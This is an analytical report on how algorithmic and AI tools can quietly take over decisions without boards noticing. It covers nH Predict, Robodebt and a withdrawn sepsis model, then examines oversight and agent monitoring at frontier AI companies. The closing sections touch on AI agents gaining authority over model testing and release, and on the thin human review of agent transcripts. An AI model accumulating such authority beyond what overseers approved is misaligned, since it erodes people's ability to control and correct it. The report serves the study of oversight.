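The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, collected only the kind of overall rate shown in the first row. That rate rose by 0.3 percentage points while the rate for skilled nursing facilities went up ninefold. Requests for this kind of care are a small share of all requests, so the regulator could miss the change even if the data were accurate. A board that received only the overall rate would have missed it too.

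The evidence doesn't support attributing the whole increase to nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare's denials rose at all three types of facility the investigators studied, and the company says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict at two of them, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. The plaintiffs offered the court no evidence to the contrary. At Humana, another large insurer, denials for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which staff learned that such hospitals were a "high-cost intervention". The investigators couldn't establish how much Humana used automation to deny requests, so ordinary management pressure may explain much of that rise.

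Newer figures also suggest that nH Predict may not have been driving the denials. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators stopped using it for any part of prior authorisation in May 2023. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite data from the health department's inspector general showing that the company denied 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. That is slightly more than in 2022. If the algorithm had been driving these denials, the rate should have fallen after coordinators stopped using it, unless they had already adopted its standards or another tool had replaced it. The comparison is rough because it sets one month against a whole year.

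These figures also leave out the decisions where nH Predict probably matters most. They cover requests to enter a facility, but coordinators still use the algorithm to help schedule reviews of patients already there. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending coverage it issues, how long patients have been in the facility by then, and how many appeal successfully. The answers would be much better evidence about the algorithm than the admission rates are.

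#### Evidence that staff followed the prediction

Some evidence suggests that the prediction influenced decisions about individual patients. In a 2019 document, nH Predict projected that a patient would need 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. But this is one case, and an accurate forecast would often match the day a patient stopped needing care, whether or not it influenced the decision.

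A presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told Senate investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made admission decisions. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set performance goals requiring staff to keep closely to the algorithm's predictions. If that is accurate, a coordinator who thought a patient needed longer had a personal reason not to say so. The Senate investigators concluded more cautiously that staff "may have been pressured" to follow such recommendations.

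All three insurers in the investigation, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, insisted that only people issue final denials. At CVS, those people could see what the company's predictive tools had recommended, although CVS said it hadn't told them to read or rely on the recommendations. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, Blumenthal (2025) complained that the public had little more than the insurers' promises to rely on. CMS had told insurers in 2024 that they could use an algorithm to help make a coverage decision, but that basing the decision on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's circumstances would break the rules. It then proposed more reporting and further safeguards on AI, but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

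People inside UnitedHealthcare had one strong warning that something was wrong with the decisions, whatever the cause. Notes from a January 2023 meeting record a high level of appeals in this kind of care and a high rate of overturned denials. Staff at the meeting discussed using machine learning to flag cases that patients were likely to appeal. The investigators suspected that the aim was to fix only the denials that people would contest. The emails also refer to collecting better clinical information and making the correct decision early, so a more innocent reading is possible.

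The warning still applies. According to the inspector general's data, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing facility denials that patients or their doctors appealed. The share of all its denials that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and may add missing documents when they do. But across Medicare Advantage, patients challenged fewer than a tenth of denials in 2022, so many people with equally good cases may have gone without the care or paid for it themselves.

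#### Where the lawsuit stands

STAT's first article appeared in March 2023, the Senate inquiry began that May, and patients and their families sued in November. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. No court has decided whether that is true. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. These depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

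The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict and the names of the board's members. The company had argued that these were irrelevant because breaking an internal AI policy wouldn't break a contract with a patient, but the court disagreed. The court also ordered the company to produce documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to supplant physicians' decisions, and on how it had evaluated and rewarded the coordinators. The company didn't have to hand over the algorithm's source code.

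Those records could show whether the AI Review Board ever examined how coordinators used the prediction or only checked its accuracy. They aren't public, and may never be if the parties settle. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

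### Robodebt

By contrast, ministers formally approved Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Department of Human Services proposed it as a way to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. According to the library summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, the government began with a pilot and expanded the scheme in later budgets.

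The software compared the income that people had declared to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records, which it spread evenly over the year. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and claim benefits, with no other income that year. Averaging would give this person an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Even if they had declared everything correctly, they would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

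Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, the letter's recipient had to prove the calculation wrong, often with payslips from years earlier. Anyone who couldn't, or who never saw the letter, could end up with a debt that no official had properly checked.

The ministers' papers didn't make this clear. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), department staff conceived the scheme, a minute went to two ministers in February 2015, Morrison approved it, and a formal proposal then passed through Cabinet "with remarkable speed". Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found that Morrison took the proposal to Cabinet without the necessary information about what it involved. The New Daily (2023) reported that she also found he had left out the warning that using tax data in this way required a change in the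 law.

Holmes accepted that Morrison's department should have advised him of the possible legal problems, but the Commission also found that his evidence about income averaging was untrue. Morrison had testified that he was told averaging was an established practice and a basic part of how the department worked. Bill Shorten, a minister in the Labor government that followed, quotes the finding in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Morrison rejected the findings against him but expressed regret for the scheme's unintended consequences.

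Robodebt became publicly known because people who received its letters complained, publicly and in large numbers, from late 2016. But the scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had recovered A$1.76 billion with little or no human oversight, according to Sight Magazine. The Australian *Government Response* repeats the Commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

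Cabinet had the right to approve the scheme, subject to the law, and did so, which means this wasn't a de facto transfer of authority. But Cabinet had approved a proposal to recover overpayments more efficiently, and may not have understood that it would also remove the step in which an official checked whether there had been an overpayment. A signed approval therefore isn't good evidence that the people who gave it knew what they were handing over. A committee that approves "automated screening with human review" can make the same mistake on a smaller scale if nobody explains what the reviewer will see.

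### A committee that switched a system off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert came from a widely used model by Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software. The model scored patients' risk and warned staff about those with high scores, so that a clinician could decide whether to act.

Then Covid-19 brought in new patients, many with fevers and other signs that the model associated with sepsis. Their illness was viral, so the patterns the model relied on no longer held, and staff started getting false alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the hospital's committee for clinical AI took the model out of use in response. A co-author chaired that committee, so the account is well informed but not independent.

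The committee did what an oversight body is supposed to do. It had the power to withdraw a system, learned of the problem quickly, and acted within weeks of the first wave of patients, without a tragedy or lawsuit to prompt it.

This case only partly matches a de facto transfer of authority. The committee found that the model's output had become unreliable, but nothing in the account suggests that staff had stopped making their own decisions. The alerts were a problem because staff could see that many of them were wrong. A false alarm interrupts a busy nurse and gives them good reason to complain, but nobody is interrupted when a ranking tool puts weak candidates at the top and a tired manager accepts the list. Hospitals may therefore be much better at catching systems that annoy their staff than systems their staff have come to rely on.

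No well-documented public case seems to show a committee noticing that an advisory system had begun to determine decisions and reducing its role for that reason. One possible exception is UnitedHealth, whose coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorisation in May 2023, according to its court filing. A committee that had noticed such a shift might have ordered this change, but the filing doesn't give a reason for it or identify who made it. The company may have been reacting to publicity, since STAT had published its first article two months earlier and the Senate inquiry began in May. The AI Review Board's records might show which explanation is right.

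Even when an objection succeeds, an organization may only partly make the change. Some of Humana's medical reviewers objected when the company's letters suggested hospice care as an alternative to a long-term acute care hospital. Medical directors agreed to remove the suggestion from the letters, but some training materials still recommended that reviewers consider it. The case involved a template rather than an algorithm, but a committee that restricts an AI tool could easily leave the old instructions in place too.

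### Which cases leave a record

Three of these four cases are public because something went badly wrong, so they are poor evidence about oversight in general. Suppose AI systems gain unapproved authority in 1,000 organisations. Committees notice and deal with 900 of these transfers and miss the other 100, five of which cause enough harm to bring an official inquiry. All five inquiries would describe a committee that failed, although committees had succeeded 90% of the time.

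Now suppose that committees notice only 100 transfers and miss 900, and that five of the missed ones again lead to an inquiry. The public record would look the same. Inquiries cannot show which case is true, however many there are, because an organisation that catches a problem early has nothing to investigate and little reason to publish. Some missed transfers would also do no harm, or even improve decisions, and these would leave no record either.

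Inquiries have a related bias towards finding that someone knew about the problem. In the Boeing case, FAA flight-test staff knew what their colleagues didn't. At UnitedHealthcare, a committee had heard about rising denials in tests, and in Australia, officials knew that the law was a problem. But in any organisation with thousands of employees, an investigator who has 280,000 pages of documents and knows the outcome will nearly always find someone who knew something. The same search at an organisation where nothing went wrong would probably turn up worrying emails too, so these cases don't establish that the warning usually exists somewhere and fails to reach the right people.

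The cases are better evidence against sweeping claims. The committee at UnitedHealthcare learned that a tool raised denials, and the one in Michigan withdrew a failing model, so committees do sometimes hear about such changes and sometimes act on them. The Boeing and Robodebt cases show that a formal approval process doesn't guarantee that the people who approve a system understand what it will do.

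To estimate how often oversight fails, researchers would need a sample of systems that weren't chosen because oversight had failed. They could pick systems at random from a list such as the US federal AI inventory and compare how staff use each one with how its overseers believe it is used. This would miss unlisted systems but include ones that never made the news.

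## Why does a gradual transfer of authority escape review?

Many AI systems probably have their paperwork in order, including some that staff no longer use as the committee expected. *Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of continuity that people tend to assume go together. A system has procedural continuity if it keeps its approval, its documentation and its place on the risk register, and operational continuity if it still does the job the committee reviewed. A system can have the first without the second, for example when a committee approves a model for summarising documents and staff start using it to rank them. The article is a short argument addressed to boards and describes no actual company, so it explains how a transfer could escape review but not how often this happens.

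### Reviews start with events

No committee can watch every system all the time, so most organisations wait for an event to prompt a review, such as a proposed purchase or launch, a contract renewal, or a customer complaint. Some also define re-approval triggers, which are changes in a system or its use that send it back to the oversight body. Each of these events has a date and gives somebody a reason to call the committee.

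A gradual transfer may produce no event that triggers a review. Nobody files a form when a reviewer starts reading two pages of a claim instead of ten. An incident report requires someone to notice an error, which becomes less likely as people check less. Erpenbach notes that a provider's routine update can also alter how a system behaves without prompting a new review, because the formal process still refers to the original authorisation.

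One simulation suggests that standard guidance is also harder to apply when the risk lies in how people use a tool. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026), a language model played four roles at a consumer lender, from the system's owner to a senior executive. It applied a well-known US risk framework to a conventional model that scores loan risk and to an AI assistant built into the daily work of the staff who assess applications. The framework was easier to apply to the conventional model, which has scores and thresholds that an organisation can check. The assistant's risks may come from how far staff rely on it and how they are supervised. A language model also graded the responses. The study is better read as a test of the framework's text, and it isn't meant to predict how real managers would behave.

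Scheduled reviews don't depend on an event, so they ought to catch what the triggers miss. Whether they do depends on what the reviewers compare.

### An insurer with 10,000 claims a quarter

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI tool to propose how much to pay on each claim. At first, people review every claim and change 18% of the tool's proposals. Six quarters later, the insurer automatically pays the 4,000 claims below a new threshold, and reviewers change 2% of the proposals for the other 6,000.

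| | At the start | Six quarters later |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the quarter | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Paid without human review | 0 | 4,000 |
| Reviewed by a person | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Changed by the reviewer | 1,800 | 120 |
| Tool's output stands | 8,200 (82%) | 9,880 (98.8%) |

Every quarter, the board committee gets a report stating that "every claim above the threshold was reviewed by a person". At first the threshold is zero, so the statement covers all 10,000 claims. Six quarters later, the threshold has risen and the statement covers 6,000. The statement is true both times, so a committee that checked it against the claims records would find no exceptions.

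The new threshold in this example left a better record than the change in reviewers' behavior. Somebody had to enter the threshold into the software, so an auditor could find out when it changed and who changed it. Nobody entered the drop in how often reviewers changed claims anywhere, yet that drop could account for most of the rise in the share of outputs that stand. If reviewers had kept changing 18% of the claims they saw, the threshold alone would have raised that share from 82% to only 89.2%. If there had been no threshold and reviewers had started changing 2% of claims instead of 18%, the share would have reached 98%. (Both figures assume that small and large claims need changing equally often.)

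These numbers could mean that the reviewers stopped thinking, or that the tool improved so much that a careful reader would now change only 2% of its proposals. As with the hiring manager who approves 95 rankings in 100, agreement alone doesn't show whether the person was informed. The committee in this example can't ask which explanation is right, because the line it reads hasn't changed.

### Small steps and the wrong comparison

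A better report would include the share of outputs that stand, but the committee could still miss the change. Suppose the rise from 82% to 98.8% was spread evenly over the six quarters, at 2.8 percentage points per quarter. A committee that investigates only when the share moves by more than five points in a quarter would never investigate. If it instead compared each quarter with the quarter of approval, it would investigate after the second quarter, when the difference reached 5.6 points.

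Accountants have faced the same weakness. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), guidance from the US securities regulator's staff, describes a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year and decides each year that $20 is too little to matter. After five years the error is $100. The staff knew of companies that had let such errors grow until correcting them would have distorted the year's results, and some had concluded that they should leave the error in place permanently. Under the bulletin, companies should measure both the year's $20 and the accumulated $100, and correct the accounts if either is material. The parallel with the insurer is imperfect because the $100 is an error by definition, whereas a rise in the share of outputs that stand might be an improvement.

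People may also take a gradual change less seriously even when they can see it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues, compared reactions to continuous data, such as average temperatures, with reactions to either-or data, such as whether a lake froze each winter. People perceived a greater impact from climate change when they saw the either-or data. The NOMIS Foundation's *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025) puts the difference at 0.40 standard deviations across experiments with 799 people. A director might likewise take a gently rising line less seriously than a chart of the quarters in which reviewers changed at least one claim in ten. However, nobody seems to have tried the comparison with directors and board papers.

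A more famous set of experiments is no longer safe to rely on, although it would fit the insurer almost exactly. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported four laboratory studies in which participants had to catch cheating. Participants were reportedly less likely to criticise behaviour that got worse slowly than all at once. Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one representative study, which didn't confirm the result. In February 2025, he wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators give information about the data behind their joint papers.

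The argument that boards miss gradual transfers is therefore stronger when it is based on what triggers a review and what reviewers compare than when it assumes that people can't see slow change.

### When the exception becomes normal

Research on accidents offers another reason why review can fail, one that applies even when people report every step. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decisions before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets. NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals.

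In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she reconstructed the history of the space shuttle's boosters from an archive of more than 122,000 pages. Engineers repeatedly found damage after a flight, treated it as a possible sign of danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The first such decision set a numerical limit on tolerable damage. When the next mission succeeded, that decision became a precedent, and over time the engineers accepted more and more damage. Vaughan calls this process, in which something that once counted as a departure from the rules becomes normal after enough uneventful repetitions, the normalization of deviance.

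Before every launch, NASA put its risk assessments through four levels of formal, deliberately adversarial review. At the lowest level, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top level, the same material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the ambiguity and contradictory data were gone. NASA's outside safety regulators were independent, but they inspected infrequently and didn't hear about a problem unless the engineers had defined it as serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The division of work and the shortening of reports are enough to hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody tries to hide it.

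More frequent meetings may not solve the problem. Every launch triggered a review, and everyone knew about the damage, but the reviewers compared it with what they had accepted last time. An insurer's committee that met every week could likewise compare each transfer of authority with the last one it accepted.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) stresses another part of the Challenger story, the reversal of the burden of proof. NASA once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but under schedule pressure those who wanted to delay had to show that it was unsafe. A similar reversal can happen with an AI tool even without pressure. The project team has to show that the tool works before it is approved, but afterwards a reviewer who thinks her colleagues rely on it too much has to show that something has gone wrong. She probably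 has neither the data nor the time to do so.

The military researcher Scott Snook describes a different kind of drift, "practical drift", in which what people do slowly separates from the written procedure. In *Friendly Fire*, he uses it to explain part of what happened in April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. After almost two years, investigators had found no culprit. Snook concludes that everyone had behaved much as one would expect. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises the cause of practical drift as a mismatch between rules, which are general and fixed, and tasks, which are local and keep changing. People find that they can't do the job if they follow every rule, so they work around some of them.

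NASA changed its official standard through a series of recorded decisions, whereas in Snook's account the rule stays the same and people depart from it. Both could happen at the insurer. If managers raise the automatic-payment threshold from $200 to $300 because $200 caused no trouble, and later to $400 for the same reason, they are building precedents as NASA did. If the manual still requires reviewers to read the whole file but they have learned to read only the summary, that is practical drift. An auditor might find the precedents by reading the decisions in order, but would have to watch people work to find the drift.

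Drift also changes what newcomers learn. In Schulich School of Business' *How Organizations Slowly Change Over Time*, Professor Voronov says drift alters the practices people associate with a role, and so their idea of what is normal. A claims reviewer who joins the insurer in the sixth quarter would learn that the job is to approve nearly everything. She would have no earlier practice to compare it with, so she wouldn't think she had given anything up.

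These accounts have a good deal of support. Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of 33 studies that found consistent evidence of such dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The review shows that drift occurs across these industries, but not that it usually escapes correction. Barkett and colleagues chose their own three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Research on disasters is also biased towards failures, as official inquiries are.

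A scorched O-ring was physical evidence that something was wrong, and engineers had to explain it away. But an insurance reviewer who unknowingly accepts a wrong payment proposed by an AI tool has nothing to explain away, so she may never treat the problem as a warning.

### Managers who report on their own projects

The executive who runs the claims department is usually also the person who reports on the tool to the committee. Suppose she championed the tool and her bonus depends on the savings. When the override rate falls, she has to decide whether that is a success or a warning. She has a reason to call it a success, and may sincerely believe it is. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They were writing about auditors whose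 independence failed in a series of financial scandals, but the executive is in a similar position.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows when it would also pay her to keep quiet. Here the board is the principal and the executive is the agent. She has some information that would make it easier for the board to investigate, such as the override rate. If the board investigates and then makes its own choice, she gets a fraction β of her best possible benefit. If it doesn't, she gets her own way whenever she knows what she wants, which happens with probability e. Aghion and Tirole show that she gains from sharing the information only if

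β > e

If she knows her business well (e = 0.9) but the board's choice would give her only 60% of what she wants (β = 0.6), she does better by leaving out the override rate. If the two sides want nearly the same thing (β = 0.95), she does better by including it. Boards are therefore least likely to get this information when they most need it. In the same model, an executive who holds the formal right to decide always benefits from a better-informed board, because it can't overrule her, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold in a richer model.

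Even an executive who wanted to report everything might not have all the information. The committee's secretary keeps the approval, the IT department the threshold, and the claims department the staffing plan. *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that an organisation's descriptions of who may decide diverge because different teams build and maintain them on different timetables. It adds that human judgement used to compensate for the mismatch, and that AI agents remove that judgement. At the insurer, an experienced reviewer might once have noticed that a claim fell outside what the committee had in mind and passed it to a colleague, but no reviewer sees a claim that the software pays automatically.

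### Rival explanations

All of this assumes that the board would have acted if it had known. A board might do nothing while a tool takes over a decision for at least four other reasons, and they call for different remedies.

#### The directors lack expertise or time

Directors often give this explanation, as most of those in PwC's survey did. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. They also show that when several owners share a return, each may investigate less, because each gets only part of the benefit and can hope others will do the work. A board of ten could easily have the same problem with a long annex on claims software.

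But expertise wouldn't have helped much at the insurer. Even a director with a doctorate in machine learning couldn't have worked out from a sentence about claims above the threshold that the tool's output now stood in 98.8% of cases. She might have been more likely to ask where the threshold was, and that could have been enough. So expertise probably matters because of the questions it prompts, and a director with no technical background could learn to ask the same ones.

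#### Management knows and doesn't say

Concealment does happen. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator's training group about MCAS. But Vaughan's work shows how easy it is to see concealment where there was none. The presidential commission on Challenger concluded that managers had broken rules and suppressed information. Vaughan began with the same assumption but gave it up after finding that the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules.

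For instance, the commission took a manager's repeated "waiving" of a launch restriction to mean that he ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review. The commission's main volume also reported that a technician had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977, but his memo said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and listed options for fixing it. Vaughan concluded that the disaster resulted from mistake rather than misconduct, although engineers objected to the launch the night before and managers overruled them.

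In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan challenges the assumption that punishment deters misconduct because people weigh the consequences in advance. Fines may well deter an executive from deleting the override rate from a report, but they will do little if the executive never thought to include it.

#### The board prefers not to know

Drift often saves money. Suppose the insurer's reviewers initially spent 15 minutes on each of 10,000 claims a quarter and now spend five minutes on each of 6,000. Their quarterly work has fallen from 2,500 hours to 500. A director who asked whether the remaining reviews were meaningful might have to restore some of the 2,000 hours saved.

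Catino (2026) argues that supervisors largely tolerate departures from the rules until something critical happens, and that people break rules for the same reasons that make organisations efficient. This tolerance can be deliberate, or so habitual that nobody would recognise it as a choice. It is hard for outsiders to prove that it is deliberate, because a board that avoids a question leaves much the same record as a board that never thought of it.

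#### Limited monitoring is sensible

It is possible that nothing has gone wrong, which would weaken the case against the board. At $50 an hour, the 2,000 hours saved are worth $100,000 a quarter. Suppose the tool now proposes the wrong amount in 5% of claims, or 500, and the reviewers correct 120 of them. Returning to full review could fix at most the other 380, so it would pay for itself only if the average uncorrected error cost more than about $263. For small claims on broken phones, the insurer may be right not to spend the money.

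Aghion and Tirole go further. Because subordinates in their model work harder when the boss interferes less, it is always optimal for a firm to be somewhat overloaded, with more subordinates than the boss can supervise well. The overload convinces them that she won't interfere all the time. (Promising to spend the time playing golf wouldn't work, they note, since nobody would believe it.)

That argument fits the claims executive better than the software. The executive might stop suggesting improvements if the committee questioned every setting, but the software has no motivation to lose. Aghion and Tirole also restrict their result to cases where nobody knows in advance which action is right. Where both sides already know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more monitoring produces better behaviour. Approving a claim without reading it, when the manual requires reading,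 looks much more like that second kind of case.

The 5% is also a weak point in the $263 calculation. The insurer used to find errors mainly through careful review, and it now does less of that, so the number that would justify less checking becomes less reliable as checking declines. The calculation also leaves out errors that customers bear, such as an underpayment that nobody appeals. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* suggests that monitoring is worth its cost when an AI might be useful but its quality is uncertain, keeps changing and affects decisions that matter. An organisation can reject a consistently poor AI without elaborate governance. Light monitoring could be sensible for years for small phone claims, but not for disability claims.

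### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can apply to the same board, and a published inquiry usually can't show how much each one contributed. The following evidence would help determine this.

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing triggered a review | Committees catch a sudden shift in a tool's role but miss an equally large gradual one | They miss both equally often |
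| Lack of expertise or time | Given the same papers, directors with more technical knowledge or more time spot the shift more often | They do no better |
| Concealment | A draft report contained the override rate and someone removed it | Nobody in management had ever calculated it |
| Preference not to know | Directors turned down an offer of the figure | Directors asked for it and management couldn't supply it |
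| Sensible limits on monitoring | Minutes record the decision to check less and the reasons, and riskier decisions get closer checks | Nobody chose the level of checking, and it is the same for trivial and serious cases |

A board's influence is hard to judge from how often it overrules management, though counting overrulings would be easier. Aghion and Tirole suggest this count as one measure of real authority, but warn that people don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. A board that never overrules anyone may have no influence, or so much that managers bring only proposals it will like.

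The first two rows of the table are the easiest to test, because researchers wouldn't need access to anyone's emails. They could give several hundred directors invented board papers about the same claims tool. Some directors would see the tool's role jump in one quarter, and others would see it grow over six. Within each group, some would get only the line about claims above the threshold, while others would also get the share of outputs that stand. If directors who saw that share caught the gradual change as often as the sudden one, the main problem would be the contents of the report. If they still missed the gradual change, Gino and Bazerman's discredited claim might be right after all, at least for directors.

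## What can the boards of frontier AI companies see?

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, now use those models to help build the next ones. AI agents write the code, run experiments and check other agents' work. An agent at one of these companies could gain authority over how the company tests its models and whether it releases them, rather than over payments, as an insurer's claims tool can. These companies' boards have two advantages over most others. Some directors are experts in the technology, and outside researchers have recently started working inside the companies.

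### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has unusually direct power over individual AI systems. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, the committee has the final say on new model releases and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024, OpenAI described slightly narrower powers, saying that executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed any concerns. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can also require safety measures, including halting a release.

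Lack of expertise is also less of a problem there than on most boards. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models on human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advised the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, an expert committee is a good sign but doesn't show that oversight works.

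Anthropic divides the job differently. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees therefore have more influence over who oversees the company than over what it does with any one model. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model that needed stronger safeguards. They had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before going ahead. The directors would then know in time to object, though the policy didn't require their consent. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, so these details may have changed.

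Google DeepMind's best-known oversight bodies are groups of managers and researchers, closer to a management AI committee than to a board committee. In April 2025 the company described two of them. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by DeepMind's chief operating officer, reviews projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures for very capable future systems. The directors with formal authority over DeepMind sit on the board of its parent company, Alphabet, and oversee many other businesses too.

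### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

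1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

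The fourth layer would help with one problem in the insurer example, where the executive who championed a tool also wrote the board's report on it. Under the accord, the committee hears from the people who run the controls and from outsiders with no stake in the product. But the reports cover whether the controls work. If researchers gradually stop questioning what their agents propose, every control could still be working, and an auditor might have nothing to report.

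The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms the same way. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

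It is hard to tell how much the companies have changed as a result. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) notes that the six had already adopted several of the practices. Since then, the visible activity has mostly concerned the third layer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic mentions the accord's pledge on external evaluators when announcing new access for one evaluator. OpenAI presents its programme for outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of the programme, thinks that is plausible.

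There is much less evidence about the fourth layer. OpenAI's committee existed two years before the accord. Meta already had a privacy and product compliance committee that oversees AI, which might count if it receives the right reports. It is unclear whether Google, Anthropic, xAI and NVIDIA have created or designated a committee for this purpose, since most coverage of the accord dates from the week of the signing.

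### The work that AI leads

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of how much these companies delegate to AI. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wrote it for policymakers in November 2026. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research and development to AI agents. It would be complete when agents developed their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. Unlike a de facto authority transfer, handoff includes delegation that a company's leaders have knowingly approved.

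Their main figures come from the companies' own publications.

| Figure | Original source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic | Research and development work that AI "leads" |
| Above 90% | Anthropic | Work where AI at least "collaborates" |
| About 50 a week, from roughly 100,000 flagged | Anthropic | Transcripts of agent activity that people review |
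| 0.001% to 0.01% | OpenAI, March 2026 | Internal coding-agent sessions escalated for review |

The first two figures are from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They use a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "collaborates" when it does large chunks of a task under close human direction. It "leads" when it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. Anthropic found that its AI model, Claude, was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

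IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, explains how Anthropic produced them. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. A model might overrate its own contribution, or miss work that people did away from their keyboards. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for modest errors to explain, but a director shouldn't read much into a difference as small as that between 26% and 30%.

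This shift was also fast, averaging more than 12 percentage points a quarter over the six months. A committee that received the figure and investigated any quarterly move of more than five points, like the one in the insurer example, would have noticed it.

### Fifty transcripts a week

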